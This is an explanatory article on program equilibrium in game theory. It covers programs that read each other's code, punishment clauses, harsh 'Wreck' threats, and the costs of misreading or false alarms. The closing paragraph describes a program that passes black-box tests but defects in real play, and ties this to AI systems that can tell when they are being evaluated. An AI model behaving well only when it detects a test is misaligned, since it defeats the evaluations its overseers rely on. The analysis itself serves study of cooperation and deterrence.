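# The Cost of Harsh Threats Between Programs That Read Each Other's Code

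## How programs that read each other can punish

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other program's source code and then picks a move for the player who submitted it. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, mostly because two self-interested players can cooperate in them where ordinary game theory predicts that they will not. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, was thinking of software agents that act for people on the Internet, such as the proxies that bid on eBay. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, also have in mind AI agents, smart contracts and human institutions with transparent rules.

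Each program cooperates with a suitable partner and punishes any other. This threat gives a player who expects to face such a program a reason to submit a suitable one.

### The base game

The programs choose moves in an ordinary game, called the base game. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Oesterheld describes a simple version in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Two strangers each choose between taking 1 for themselves (defecting) and giving the other 3 (cooperating), and each cares only about their own total.

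| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff. Defecting always earns a player 1 more than cooperating, giving 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. It also reduces the other player's payoff by 3. If both players reason this way, they both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone.

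### Choosing programs instead of moves

In the program game, both players submit their programs at the same time. Let p₁(p₂) be the move that program p₁ outputs when its input is the text of p₂. Player 1's payoff is then u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)), where u₁ is player 1's payoff from the table above. The rules ensure that the text each program reads is the program its opponent actually runs.

Tennenholtz calls a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. For player 1 this means that, for every alternative program q,

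u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)) ≥ u₁(q(p₂), p₂(q)).

This is the ordinary Nash condition, applied to the choice of program. It differs from the base game's condition in the last term. In the base game, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting doesn't change the other player's move. Here the other program reads q and may play something else as a result. Submitting q instead of the program the equilibrium calls for is a deviation, and the other program's reaction can make it unprofitable.

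Some pairs of programs might never finish running, so the theory needs a convention for them. Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, in which every program halts. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, instead gives each player a default move that counts as their choice if their program returns no usable answer.

Reading each other's code does not by itself make programs cooperate. If both players submit a program that ignores its input and defects, neither gains by switching, since the other program will defect regardless. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that for every Nash equilibrium of the base game in which the players do not randomise, a pair of programs that always play those moves is an equilibrium of the program game. Mutual defection therefore remains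 an equilibrium, but the program game adds others.

### CliqueBot

The first such addition is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 article. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, arrived at it independently and learned of McAfee's article just before going to press. Rubinstein's book and Tennenholtz's paper, which gave the equilibrium concept its name, both build on the same idea. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call the program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

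It is not obvious that anyone can write such a program. Rubinstein points out that a program cannot contain a full copy of itself to compare with the input, because the whole program is always longer than any text stored inside it. Howard solves this by storing only the first half of the program as quoted text. The program then checks that the other program consists of that half followed by the same half in quotation marks. Howard prints a working 37-line version in BASIC. Many later papers instead assume that each program can read its own source code, and Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, remarks that the results are the same either way.

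Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If player 1 instead submits any other program q, however clever, the texts differ and player 2's CliqueBot defects. Player 1 then gets 0 if q cooperates and 1 if q defects, so no deviation does better than 1. The same is true for player 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and both players cooperate in a game that they play only once.

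Howard illustrates the advantage with an imaginary tournament in which five programs that always defect and five copies of his version of CliqueBot each play every other entrant once. With his payoffs (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection), the defectors finish with 9 points apiece and the copies with 13. With the payoffs in the table above, the defectors still finish with 9 but the copies finish with 17, because each copy earns 3 points against each of the four other copies and 1 against each of the five defectors.

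What happens when both players submit the equilibrium programs is called on-path. With CliqueBot, the texts match and both programs cooperate. What would happen only if somebody deviated is called off-path. The words "otherwise, defect" are CliqueBot's punishment clause, the part of the program that sets what it plays against a program it classifies as deviating. This clause never runs in equilibrium, but without it CliqueBot would cooperate with everybody, and the other player could submit a defector and get a payoff of 4.

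A difference in text triggers the clause. CliqueBot defects against a program that always cooperates and against a copy of itself with one extra space.

### Programs that judge behaviour

Later authors wanted programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. Two designs are common.

FairBot, from Barasz and colleagues, searches for a proof in a formal system (they use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers) that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is such a proof and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. The system can prove that premise for the statement "FairBot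 cooperates with FairBot", because FairBot's code makes it cooperate whenever there is a proof that the other program will. Searching through all possible proofs would take forever, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that the argument still holds when the program checks only proofs up to some sufficiently large length.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) checks in two steps that two FairBots form an equilibrium. On-path, Löb's theorem implies that both cooperate, so each player gets 3. Off-path, a player can get more than 3 only by submitting a program that defects while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program cooperates, and no such proof exists for a defector if the formal system proves only true things. The defector therefore gets 1. FairBot can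 prove that a program that always cooperates will cooperate, so a player who submits one still gets 3.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) introduced the second design, the ε-grounded FairBot. With some small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the resulting move. If ε were zero, two of these programs would simulate each other forever. With ε above zero, each nested simulation has a chance ε of stopping with a cooperative move, and every level above copies that move, so both programs cooperate. The chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 19 for ε = 1/20.

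The punishment here is the copying. A player who submits an unconditional defector gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε. That average is at most 3 as long as ε is at most 2/3, which is the bound Oesterheld gives for the equilibrium.

### Punishment without a later round

Game theorists could already explain how threats can sustain cooperation when players meet repeatedly. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* covers the standard strategies for punishing a player who fails to cooperate. Under the grim strategy, a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Under tit for tat, a player cooperates first and then copies the other's previous move.

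All of these punish a defection only after it has happened. A player who defects against the grim strategy gets 4 in that round and 1 in each later round, instead of 3 in every round. Suppose that after each round there is another one with probability δ. The defector gains 1 now and loses 2 in each later round, and the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). The threat deters only if 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which means δ must be at least 1/3. Howard notes that if both players know in advance which round is the last, they defect in every round in every equilibrium.

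The program game does not require this condition. The programs read each other before either one moves, so the punishment comes in the same move as the deviation. Someone who submits a defector against CliqueBot never receives the 4, whether or not the two players will meet again.

Another difference is that a tit-for-tat player reacts to a defection that has already happened, while a player in the program game responds, as Rubinstein puts it, to the entire description of the opponent, before the opponent has acted. The program game also has no later round in which to make amends. Two tit-for-tat players who start retaliating against each other can return to cooperation if one of them lets a defection pass, but a program game ends as soon as the punishment is carried out.

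Oesterheld describes the ε-grounded FairBot to Filan as a kind of instantaneous tit for tat, and Cooper and colleagues treat its nested simulations as the rounds of a repeated game. But only the one real move produces payoffs, and that move already includes the punishment.

### The floor, and a move that lowers it

A punisher can push a deviator's payoff only so far down, because the deviator also chooses a move. The lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible is that player's minimax payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's best reply earns 4 if the other player cooperates and 1 if the other defects, so the minimax payoff is 1 and defecting is the harshest punishment. In Tennenholtz's general construction, which works for any number of players, every program holds a lone deviator to exactly this payoff. He uses this construction to derive a theorem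 about which outcomes a program equilibrium can support.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is an unusual case, though, because a CliqueBot gives up nothing by punishing a defector. Defecting is what a self-interested player would do anyway, and it earns the CliqueBot 1 instead of 0. Oesterheld remarks in the same interview that punishing usually means doing something you would not otherwise want to do.

Suppose the game has a third move, called Wreck. If either player chooses it, both get 3 − L, which is L less than they each get from mutual cooperation.

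| | Cooperate | Defect | Wreck |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3 − L, 3 − L |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3 − L, 3 − L |
| **Wreck** | 3 − L, 3 − L | 3 − L, 3 − L | 3 − L, 3 − L |

At L = 2, Wreck is as bad as mutual defection. It gets worse as L rises, and at L = 10 each player ends up at −7. A player choosing moves directly would have no use for Wreck when L is more than 2, because Defect earns more against a cooperator or a defector and the same against Wreck. But Wreck makes a harsher punishment possible. Once one player chooses it, the other's move makes no difference, so the minimax payoff falls from 1 to 3 − L.

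A modified CliqueBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself and punishes any other program by playing Wreck. Two copies still get 3 each. A deviator gets 3 − L whatever their program does, which is less than 3 for any positive L, so the pair is still a program equilibrium. With L = 10, the deviator gets −7 instead of 3, compared with at most 1 against the original CliqueBot.

The player who submitted the punishing program falls to −7 too. If the deviator's program cooperates or defects, defecting against it would have brought that player at least 1, so punishing lowers the player's payoff by 8 or more. Punishing loses nothing extra if the deviator's program plays Wreck, since both players get −7 anyway. If people had to carry out such threats by hand after seeing the deviation, the punisher would have every reason to relent, and a partner who foresaw this might not take the threat seriously.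 For this reason, game theorists often require that a threat in a repeated game be one the punisher would still want to carry out when the time comes. In the program game, the player can't relent after seeing the deviation, because the program is already submitted and plays Wreck when the texts do not match.

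## Why the harshest threat appears to cost nothing

Two players who submit the version of CliqueBot that threatens Wreck each get 3, the same as two players who submit the ordinary version, because neither program carries out its threat of −7. The same holds well beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the standard theorem about program games is proved with a construction that always uses the harshest punishment the game allows.

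### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz worked out which payoffs players can reach in a program equilibrium. The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that the players can produce them on average by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random. They must also be individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least their minimax payoff. In the modern statement by Cooper and colleagues, a set of payoffs comes from some program equilibrium if and only if it meets both conditions. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, a name that comes from repeated games, where the origins of the result are hazy (Rasmusen 2005, *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*).

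In Tennenholtz's proof, all the players submit the same program. It lists each player's agreed move and, for each possible deviator, what every other player should do to hold that deviator to the minimax payoff. When the program runs, it compares each other player's program with its own text, one after another. At the first mismatch, it plays its part in punishing that player and stops. If it finds no mismatch, it plays its agreed move.

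A lone deviator therefore gets at most the minimax payoff, which is no more than the agreed payoff, so it gains nothing by deviating. In a two-player game, no equilibrium can give a player less than the minimax payoff, because a player can always submit a program that ignores its input and randomises between moves in proportions that guarantee that payoff whatever the other player does. John von Neumann proved that such proportions exist.

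The theorem also covers unequal bargains. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs from the table, the full cooperator averages 1.8 and the partner 3.4. If the full cooperator submits any other program, it gets at most 1, because the partner's program then always defects. The bargain would hold even if the partner cooperated only a third of the time.

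If the game includes Wreck and L is more than 2, only Wreck holds a deviator to the minimax payoff of 3 − L. Tennenholtz's program therefore plays Wreck against a deviator, even if defecting would have been enough. The lower minimax payoff also lets players enforce worse bargains. Fortnow (2008) later proved a folk theorem for a model in which the computing time a program uses reduces its player's payoff. But a punishment clause that never runs uses no computing time, however harsh it is.

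### Why the size of the threat drops out

Suppose two players have agreed to cooperate and are deciding how harsh to make their punishment clause. If both submit the agreed program, each gets the mutual cooperation payoff of 3, however harsh the clause is. The clause affects only a player who deviates, who loses L and gets 3 − L. The agreement is an equilibrium if 3 ≥ 3 − L, which holds for every positive L.

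| L | Payoff to each player in equilibrium | Payoff to a lone deviator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | −7 |
| 1,000 | 3 | −997 |

A harsher threat also deters at least as many deviations. Suppose a player gets an extra benefit b for deviating, perhaps a bribe from a third party. They deviate only if 3 − L + b is more than 3, so the threat deters everyone whose b is at most L. Raising L from 2 to 1,000 also deters everyone whose b is between 2 and 1,000. Economists have used similar reasoning to argue for maximal fines.

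An author who has any doubt about what might tempt the other player therefore seems to have a reason to choose the largest L available and no reason to choose a smaller one. The threat is also credible, because the author can't relent after submitting the program.

The Nash condition allows this because it doesn't limit what players would do in situations that never arise. Rasmusen gives an extreme example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a player who always defects, one best reply is to defect until the other player has cooperated ten times, then cooperate forever. Cooperating forever with a defector would be a terrible response, but including it in the strategy doesn't lower the player's payoff because the other player never cooperates.

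### What threats and promises cost

In *Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) explained that people have to carry out a promise when it succeeds but a threat only when it fails. Someone who promises more than necessary has to hand over the excess when the other side complies, while someone who threatens to set off a grenade where tear gas would have been enough loses nothing if the other side complies. Schelling notes that a bigger threat can still take more resources to prepare or display. For programs, even that difference disappears, because the author only has to replace one word of code.

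Schelling then asks what happens if the threat might fail. In his model, one player, Row, wants the other, Column, to comply. If Column complies, Row gets 1 and Column gets 0. If Column refuses and Row does nothing, Row gets 0 and Column gets 1. If Column refuses and Row carries out the threat, Row gets −Y and Column gets −X. Row commits in advance to carrying out the threat with probability π.

The threat gives Column a reason to comply if refusing is worth less than 0 on average:

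(1 − π) − πX < 0, or π > 1/(1 + X).

But Column refuses anyway with some probability f, perhaps because Row has misjudged what Column wants, or because the message never got through. Row's expected payoff is then

(1 − f) + f(−πY) = 1 − f − fπY.

If f is zero, π and Y drop out and Row gets 1 however terrible the threat is, which is why a harsher threat appears to do Row no harm. But if f is 0.1, X is 4 and Y is 20, a threat that Row is certain to carry out gives Row 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, which is worse than the 0 Row would get by making no threat. A threat that Row carries out slightly more than 20% of the time still deters an ordinary Column and gives Row about 0.5. Schelling concludes that Row should use the smallest threat that works.

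He reaches the same conclusion about threats that are carried out even though the other side has complied, like a guard dog that bites people who aren't trespassing. If the chance of such an accident is aπ, for some constant a, Row's expected payoff is 1 − aπ(1 + Y), which falls as the threat grows.

### What extra harshness buys

Even when f is zero, the argument shows only that harsh and mild threats do equally well. A harsh threat would need some further advantage to be better, and it has none in the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other perfectly.

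Unlike a defector in a repeated game, a detected deviator never collects the gain from defecting. Duclaux and colleagues write the payoffs of a general Prisoner's Dilemma as T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector, with T > R > P > S. A deviator facing CliqueBot gets S or P, whatever the deviator's program does, and both are less than R. T does not affect this comparison, so CliqueBot would deter defection just as well if the table offered 4,000 instead of 4 for defecting against a cooperator.

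Withdrawing cooperation therefore already deters every deviation, so lowering the deviator's payoff from 1 to −997 can't deter any more of them. The payoffs in the table should include everything the players care about, so the table is wrong for the players with a bribe b, and they aren't a counterexample.

Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, writes that a threat's value as a deterrent is proportional to the probability of carrying it out against someone who provokes you, minus the probability of carrying it out against someone who doesn't. With perfect reading, the first probability is 1 and the second is 0, so the difference is as large as it can be. Misreading weakens the deterrent by lowering the first probability and raising the second. A program that sometimes punishes good partners gives them less reason to be good.

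### Whether the harsh program is a dominated choice

A harsh program that ties with a mild one in equilibrium might still be worse overall, if it never does better and sometimes does worse. Game theorists would then say that the mild program weakly dominates the harsh one, meaning that it does at least as well against everything the opponent might do, and better against something.

When L is above 2, Defect weakly dominates Wreck in the base game, so a program that contains Wreck might seem an equally poor choice.

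This can be tested with two versions of FairBot, the program that cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will. Without a proof, the mild version defects and the harsh version plays Wreck. The two versions cooperate with each other and with copies of themselves, by the same argument from Löb's theorem that shows ordinary FairBots cooperate. Against a program that always defects, the mild version gets 1 and the harsh version gets 3 − L, which is −7 when L is 10.

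But the opponent can also read the punishment clause. Suppose the opponent's program cooperates if it finds Wreck in the other program's punishment clause and defects otherwise. The harsh FairBot proves that this opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates too and gets 3. The mild FairBot gets 1. So the mild program does not dominate the harsh one, even though Defect dominates Wreck.

An author can have a good reason to write an opponent like this. For example, an author offered a bribe of 5 for defecting gets 1 + 5 = 6 by defecting against the mild FairBot but only 3 by cooperating. Against the harsh FairBot with L = 10, defecting gets the author −7 + 5 = −2, so cooperating is better.

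An opponent that does the reverse is just as easy to write. It defects against any program whose punishment clause contains Wreck and cooperates with milder ones, so the mild FairBot gets 3 against it and the harsh one gets 3 − L. Because a program can react to any detail of the code it reads, dominance rules out very little in program games. Whether a harsh threat helps depends on which opponents the program's author expects. An opponent that has the payoffs in the table and works out its best reply to the code cooperates with both versions.

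### Threats that fire by mistake

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test for threats that players never expect to carry out. In the abstract of *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, he admits that his earlier definition of a perfect equilibrium left difficulties with parts of a game that play never reaches. To solve them, he supposed that each player aims for the equilibrium choice but has a tiny probability of making each of the other choices by mistake, as if their hand trembled.

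*Analysis of trembling hand perfect equilibria in quantum games* (2007) defines an equilibrium as trembling-hand perfect if there is at least one sequence of trembles, shrinking towards zero, along which each player's equilibrium choice remains a best reply to the other's trembling choice. Selten's version covers only finite games, so applying it to a program game requires limiting the length of the programs.

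In the base game this test eliminates Wreck. Both players choosing Wreck is a Nash equilibrium, because a player whose opponent chooses Wreck gets 3 − L whatever they do. But once each player has a small chance of choosing something else, Defect earns more than Wreck for any L above 2.

In the program game, each player makes one choice, which program to submit, and a tremble means submitting the wrong one. Two harsh CliqueBots pass this test easily. Suppose each player submits the wrong program with probability ε. A player who switches from the harsh CliqueBot loses L if the partner submits the right program and gains at most 1 + L otherwise. Switching can't help as long as ε is below L/(1 + 2L), which is 40% when L is 2 and nearly 50% when L is 1,000. So by this test the harsher threat is slightly more secure.

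Two harsh FairBots are a closer case. If nobody makes a mistake, a mild FairBot does as well against a harsh FairBot as another harsh one does, so the result depends on what the mistakes are. If the program run by mistake always defects, the harsh FairBot averages 3 − εL and the mild one 3 − 2ε. With ε = 0.001 and L = 1,000, that is 2 against 2.998. If the program run by mistake is nearly always one that cooperates with the harsh FairBot and plays Wreck against everything else, the harsh FairBot does better. The definition requires only one suitable sequence of trembles, so the harsh pair satisfies it.

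Passing Selten's test is therefore weak evidence in a threat's favour, though failing it would be more serious. *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* argues that an equilibrium that fails can't be a good prediction under any conceivable theory of improbable mistakes. The test also considers mistakes only as their probability ε approaches zero, and for any fixed L the expected damage εL approaches zero too. A real error rate does not shrink this way. At ε = 0.001, a threat with L = 2,000 reduces its author's average payoff by 2, which is everything the players gained by cooperating.

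The harsh threat would fail if players read each other's programs first and chose their moves afterwards. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) gives a definition with a separate tremble for every situation in which a player makes a decision. Under that definition, the threat works only if a player would prefer Wreck after reading a program that defects, and no player would when L is above 2. The threat works in the program game because each player makes all these decisions at once by submitting a program.

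Selten's trembles do not cover the case where a program misreads a good partner, because both players have submitted the right program and Wreck happens anyway. Oesterheld told Filan that research on program equilibrium treats robustness as an intuitive notion, with no formal definition comparable to trembling-hand equilibrium, and that a game theorist who saw his work at a conference found this strange.

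### What "free" depends on

The harsh threat has no downside only if the punishment clause never runs. This requires that the programs read each other correctly, that the players use the same cooperation scheme (the test a program applies to decide whether to cooperate with another program), and that each player knows the other's payoffs.

Duclaux and colleagues call the assumption that each program receives the other's exact code "a strong descriptive assumption". In practice, one party may be able to query a deployed AI model without seeing its inner workings, or may know only which company made it. Tennenholtz also assumes away some errors by giving a player who submits a faulty program a very low payoff and everyone else a very high one, but with Wreck in the game, a faulty program can ruin both players.

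Militaries face the same problem. Slantchev (2014) notes in *National Security Strategy* that a warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a falling satellite. During the Cold War, American bombers set off towards their targets automatically in a crisis, and could have started a war after the crisis was over if the order to turn back hadn't reached them. The fail-safe protocol therefore had them wait outside Soviet territory and return home unless they received an explicit order to attack.

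The assumption that players share a cooperation scheme is easy to miss because it is part of the definition of equilibrium, in which each player submits the program the other expects. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that earlier research focused on the equilibria of program games and not on players' failure to coordinate on one. In Oesterheld's example, two players write the same rule in different words. One writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Each program classifies the other as a deviator, and if either punishes with Wreck, both players get 3 − L.

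Conitzer (2024), in *The Complexity of Computing Robust Mediated Equilibria in Ordinal Games*, warns that players who misjudge whether a punishment is enough to deter can lose cooperation and also set off very damaging punishments that nobody meant to use. Suppose one player submits a harsh program with L = 1,000, unaware that the other has a bribe of 1,500 for defecting. The other player defects and ends up with 503, including the bribe, while the first player gets −997. If the first player had threatened only to defect, the other would still have defected, but the first player would have got 1.

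## What misreading the other program costs

Suppose player 1's program sometimes misreads player 2's program. With probability ε it raises a false alarm, punishing a program that would have cooperated. With probability m it misses a deviation, cooperating with a program that then defects. (Earlier, ε stood for other small probabilities, but from here on it is the false-alarm rate.) The punishment is Wreck, which gives each player 3 − L, where 3 is the payoff from mutual cooperation.

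### The smallest threat that deters

Player 2 can submit a program that cooperates or one that defects. The cooperating program gets 3 unless it sets off a false alarm, which costs it L, so on average it gets

3 − εL.

The defecting program gets 4 if the reader misses it and 3 − L if the reader catches it, so on average it gets

4m + (1 − m)(3 − L) = 3 + m − (1 − m)L.

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

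L ≥ m/(1 − m − ε).

The denominator is the chance of punishing a defector, 1 − m, minus the chance of punishing a cooperator, ε. According to Myerson, this difference determines how well a threat deters. If it is zero or negative, the reader punishes cooperators at least as often as defectors, and no threat works, however harsh. If it is positive, a large enough L works, so the case for harsh threats is right to the extent that a bigger threat can make up for poor reading.

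The table shows how much bigger the threat has to be when ε is 0.01. The last column is for a reader that punishes with Defect instead of Wreck.

| Missed deviations (m) | Smallest L that deters | Average payoff from cooperating at that L | Does plain defection deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.997 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 2.99 | Yes |
| 0.65 | 1.91 | 2.98 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.90 | No |
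| 0.98 | 98 | 2.02 | No |
| 0.985 | 197 | 1.03 | No |

A reader that misses one defector in five needs an L of only 0.25. "Wreck" is then a misleading name, since both players still get 2.75, far more than they get from mutual defection. The required L stays below 2 until the reader misses about two defectors in three, and then it rises steeply. At m = 0.98, the program punishes 2% of defectors and 1% of cooperators, so L must be very large for that one-point difference to deter player 2. If m is much above 0.985, the smallest L that deters is above 200. Player 2 would still cooperate, but both players would average less than 1, which is worse than mutual defection.

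The last column comes from a similar calculation. When the reader punishes by defecting, a cooperating program gets 3 − 3ε on average and a defecting one gets 1 + 3m. Plain defection therefore deters as long as

m + ε ≤ 2/3.

At that limit, the formula for Wreck gives L = 3m, which is just under 2 when ε is small. So with these payoffs, player 1 needs a punishment worse than mutual defection only if the reader misses roughly two-thirds of defectors or more. Oesterheld's bound of 2/3 for the ε-grounded FairBot is the special case with no false alarms, where m is the chance that the program cooperates without checking the other program.

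An author whose program reads worse than this can either raise L or improve the program's reading. Cutting m from 0.98 to 0.9 reduces the required L from 98 to 10.

### What a larger threat costs

Once L is large enough to deter, every further unit lowers each player's average payoff per game by ε, with no benefit. The next table gives the average payoff of two players whose programs are both written to cooperate, again with ε = 0.01. In the last column, both programs read each other's code and make mistakes independently.

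| L | One program reads | Both programs read |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.98 | 2.96 |
| 10 | 2.90 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 1.00 | −0.98 |
| 1,000 | −7.00 | −16.90 |

When only one program reads the other's code, false alarms with a threat of L = 100 lower the average payoff by 1 point per game, and L = 200 is enough to cancel the whole gain from cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players are tempted to defect, so both programs need to read. The chance of at least one false alarm then rises to 1.99%, and an L of about 100 is enough to cancel the gain.

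An author may still have reason to choose a larger L than the smallest in the first table, because they are unlikely to know m exactly and a margin adds little expected loss while L is small. Raising L from 10 to 20 adds 0.1 to the expected loss per game with one reader, and still deters if m turns out to be 0.94 instead of 0.9. The same reasoning can't justify L = 1,000. For that threat to add no more than 0.1 to the expected loss per game, ε has to be at most 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident of this, an author would have to test the program on about 30,000 cooperative programs without a single false alarm.

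Errors also weaken the agreement by giving each player a reason to drop the punishment clause. Suppose both programs punish with Wreck and, like FairBot, cooperate with any program that they expect to cooperate. If one player instead submits a program that always cooperates, one of the two sources of false alarms disappears. At L = 10, that player gets 2.90 instead of 2.80, so the original pair of programs is not an equilibrium. But once one player has dropped the clause, nothing deters the other from defecting. When programs read each other perfectly, a player gets the same payoff with or without the clause and so has no reason to drop it.

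Plain defection doesn't have this problem, because a program that defects by mistake earns its player 1 extra. If both players use programs that punish with defection, each averages 3 − 2ε, while a player who switches to unconditional cooperation averages 3 − 3ε. The wrongly punished player still loses 3, so the two players together lose 2 in each false alarm, compared with 2L under Wreck.

### Simulating with different random numbers

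A program with its partner's exact code can still misjudge what the partner will do. Suppose the partner's program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and defects if it is below 0.3. A simulation of this program uses one draw, and the real run uses another. If the draws are independent, the partner will cooperate in the simulation but defect in the real game 21% of the time, and do the reverse another 21% of the time.

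Cooper and colleagues compare two settings. In one, all the programs have access to the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to set how many rounds of play it simulates, so they all get the same number. Each program then simulates every program in the earlier rounds, by passing each one the sequence with its first few entries removed, and responds to the resulting history. A simulated program can't detect that it is being simulated, just as a player in a repeated game can't tell that a round will be the last. With this design, programs can sustain any average payoffs that the players can reach by coordinating their moves, provided each player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff.

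Even with a shared sequence, each program also has private random numbers, which a simulation can't reproduce. Cooper and colleagues deal with this by having their programs punish any opponent that reads its private numbers. Ideally, a program would punish only if those numbers affected the opponent's move, but no general procedure can determine this for every program. As a result, an opponent that reads a private number and cooperates anyway is still punished, which is a false alarm.

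In the other setting, there is no shared sequence, so each program has to run its simulations on its own random numbers. Someone can exploit this with a program that defects with probability q, using a random number that stays the same throughout a reader's simulations. The program then defects in every simulated round or in none, so simulating more rounds doesn't help. The reader detects the deviation with probability at most q, independently of what the program does in the real game. If the program defects half the time, the reader misses at least half of its real defections, and a program that defects only rarely is much harder to catch.

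Cooper and colleagues illustrate the damage with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If any of them defect while the rest cooperate, up to two defectors get 14 each and the others get nothing. Pirate 1 has priority if all three defect.
- Any pirate can hire a lawyer. If at least two do so, the lawyer enforces a fair split, and everyone gets 9 after the fee. A single lawyer has no effect on a defector.

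If the other two pirates' programs both detect pirate 1's defection, they can both hire lawyers and limit pirate 1's payoff to 9. With shared random numbers this threat works, and all three can cooperate. Without them, suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. Each of the other programs detects a defection in its own simulation with probability 3/4, independently of the other, so both hire lawyers in only 9 games out of 16. In the rest, pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting or 10 by cooperating, an average of 13. Pirate 1's overall average is therefore 10.75, which is more than the 10 from always cooperating. If the other programs punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

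Better simulation can't fix this. Cooper and colleagues prove that the pirates can't sustain full cooperation with any programs that use each other's code only by running it, as long as no program responds to a deviation by running forever.

In the pirate example, the errors are missed deviations. False alarms become a problem when the agreement includes random moves. In another example, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 then returns either $2 or $4. Suppose they agree that player 1 will send the money and player 2 will return $2 or $4 with roughly equal probability. If player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and keeps the money whenever the simulation returns $2, it punishes an honest partner about half the time.

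The original ε-grounded programs, which respond to one simulated move, can't sustain this agreement. The later programs can, even without shared random numbers. Player 2's program repeats a sequence of moves over the simulated rounds, in close to the agreed proportions. Player 1's program has access to the history, so it can tell whether a move was a departure from the sequence or an unlucky draw.

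### Seeing only part of the other program

Often a program won't have its opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. A transparency map determines which belief each possible program produces in its opponent. If the map always identifies the exact program, this is the ordinary program game. If every program produces the same belief, programs get no information about their opponents, and submitting a program amounts to choosing a move.

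They also adapt a version of FairBot that searches for proofs up to a fixed length. For each program on the list, the adapted version searches for a proof that the program would cooperate. It adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α, which they call the caution parameter. A lower α leads to more missed deviations and fewer false alarms.

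The original program's guarantee that it never cooperates with a defector no longer holds after the change. A proof can show that a program on the list would cooperate, but the real opponent may be a different program. The proofs also describe what each program would do if it knew which program it was facing, but each has only a belief about that.

Suppose two programs, one that cooperates and one that always defects, both lead to a belief that puts 90% on the cooperator and 10% on the defector. With α = 0.8, the adapted program cooperates with both, so it misses the defection every time. With α = 0.95, it punishes both, so it raises a false alarm every time. In both cases m + ε equals 1, and the formula gives no L that deters Player 2 from submitting the defector. Player 2 gets the same treatment whichever program it submits, so it gains 1 by defecting if the other player cooperates.

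Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. They say a player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program the player might submit and whatever belief it might receive, the player could swap that program for one that makes any chosen move and looks the same to the opponent. If both players have undetectable deviations, the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomising are the base game's equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. If Wreck is available, both players choosing Wreck is also an equilibrium, but that isn't the outcome an author would add the threat to get.

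One practical case is black-box testing, where an author can observe only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs. The other player can then submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and defects on others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters this only if the program can't distinguish the real situation from a test, and they connect the problem to AI systems that can tell when someone is evaluating them.

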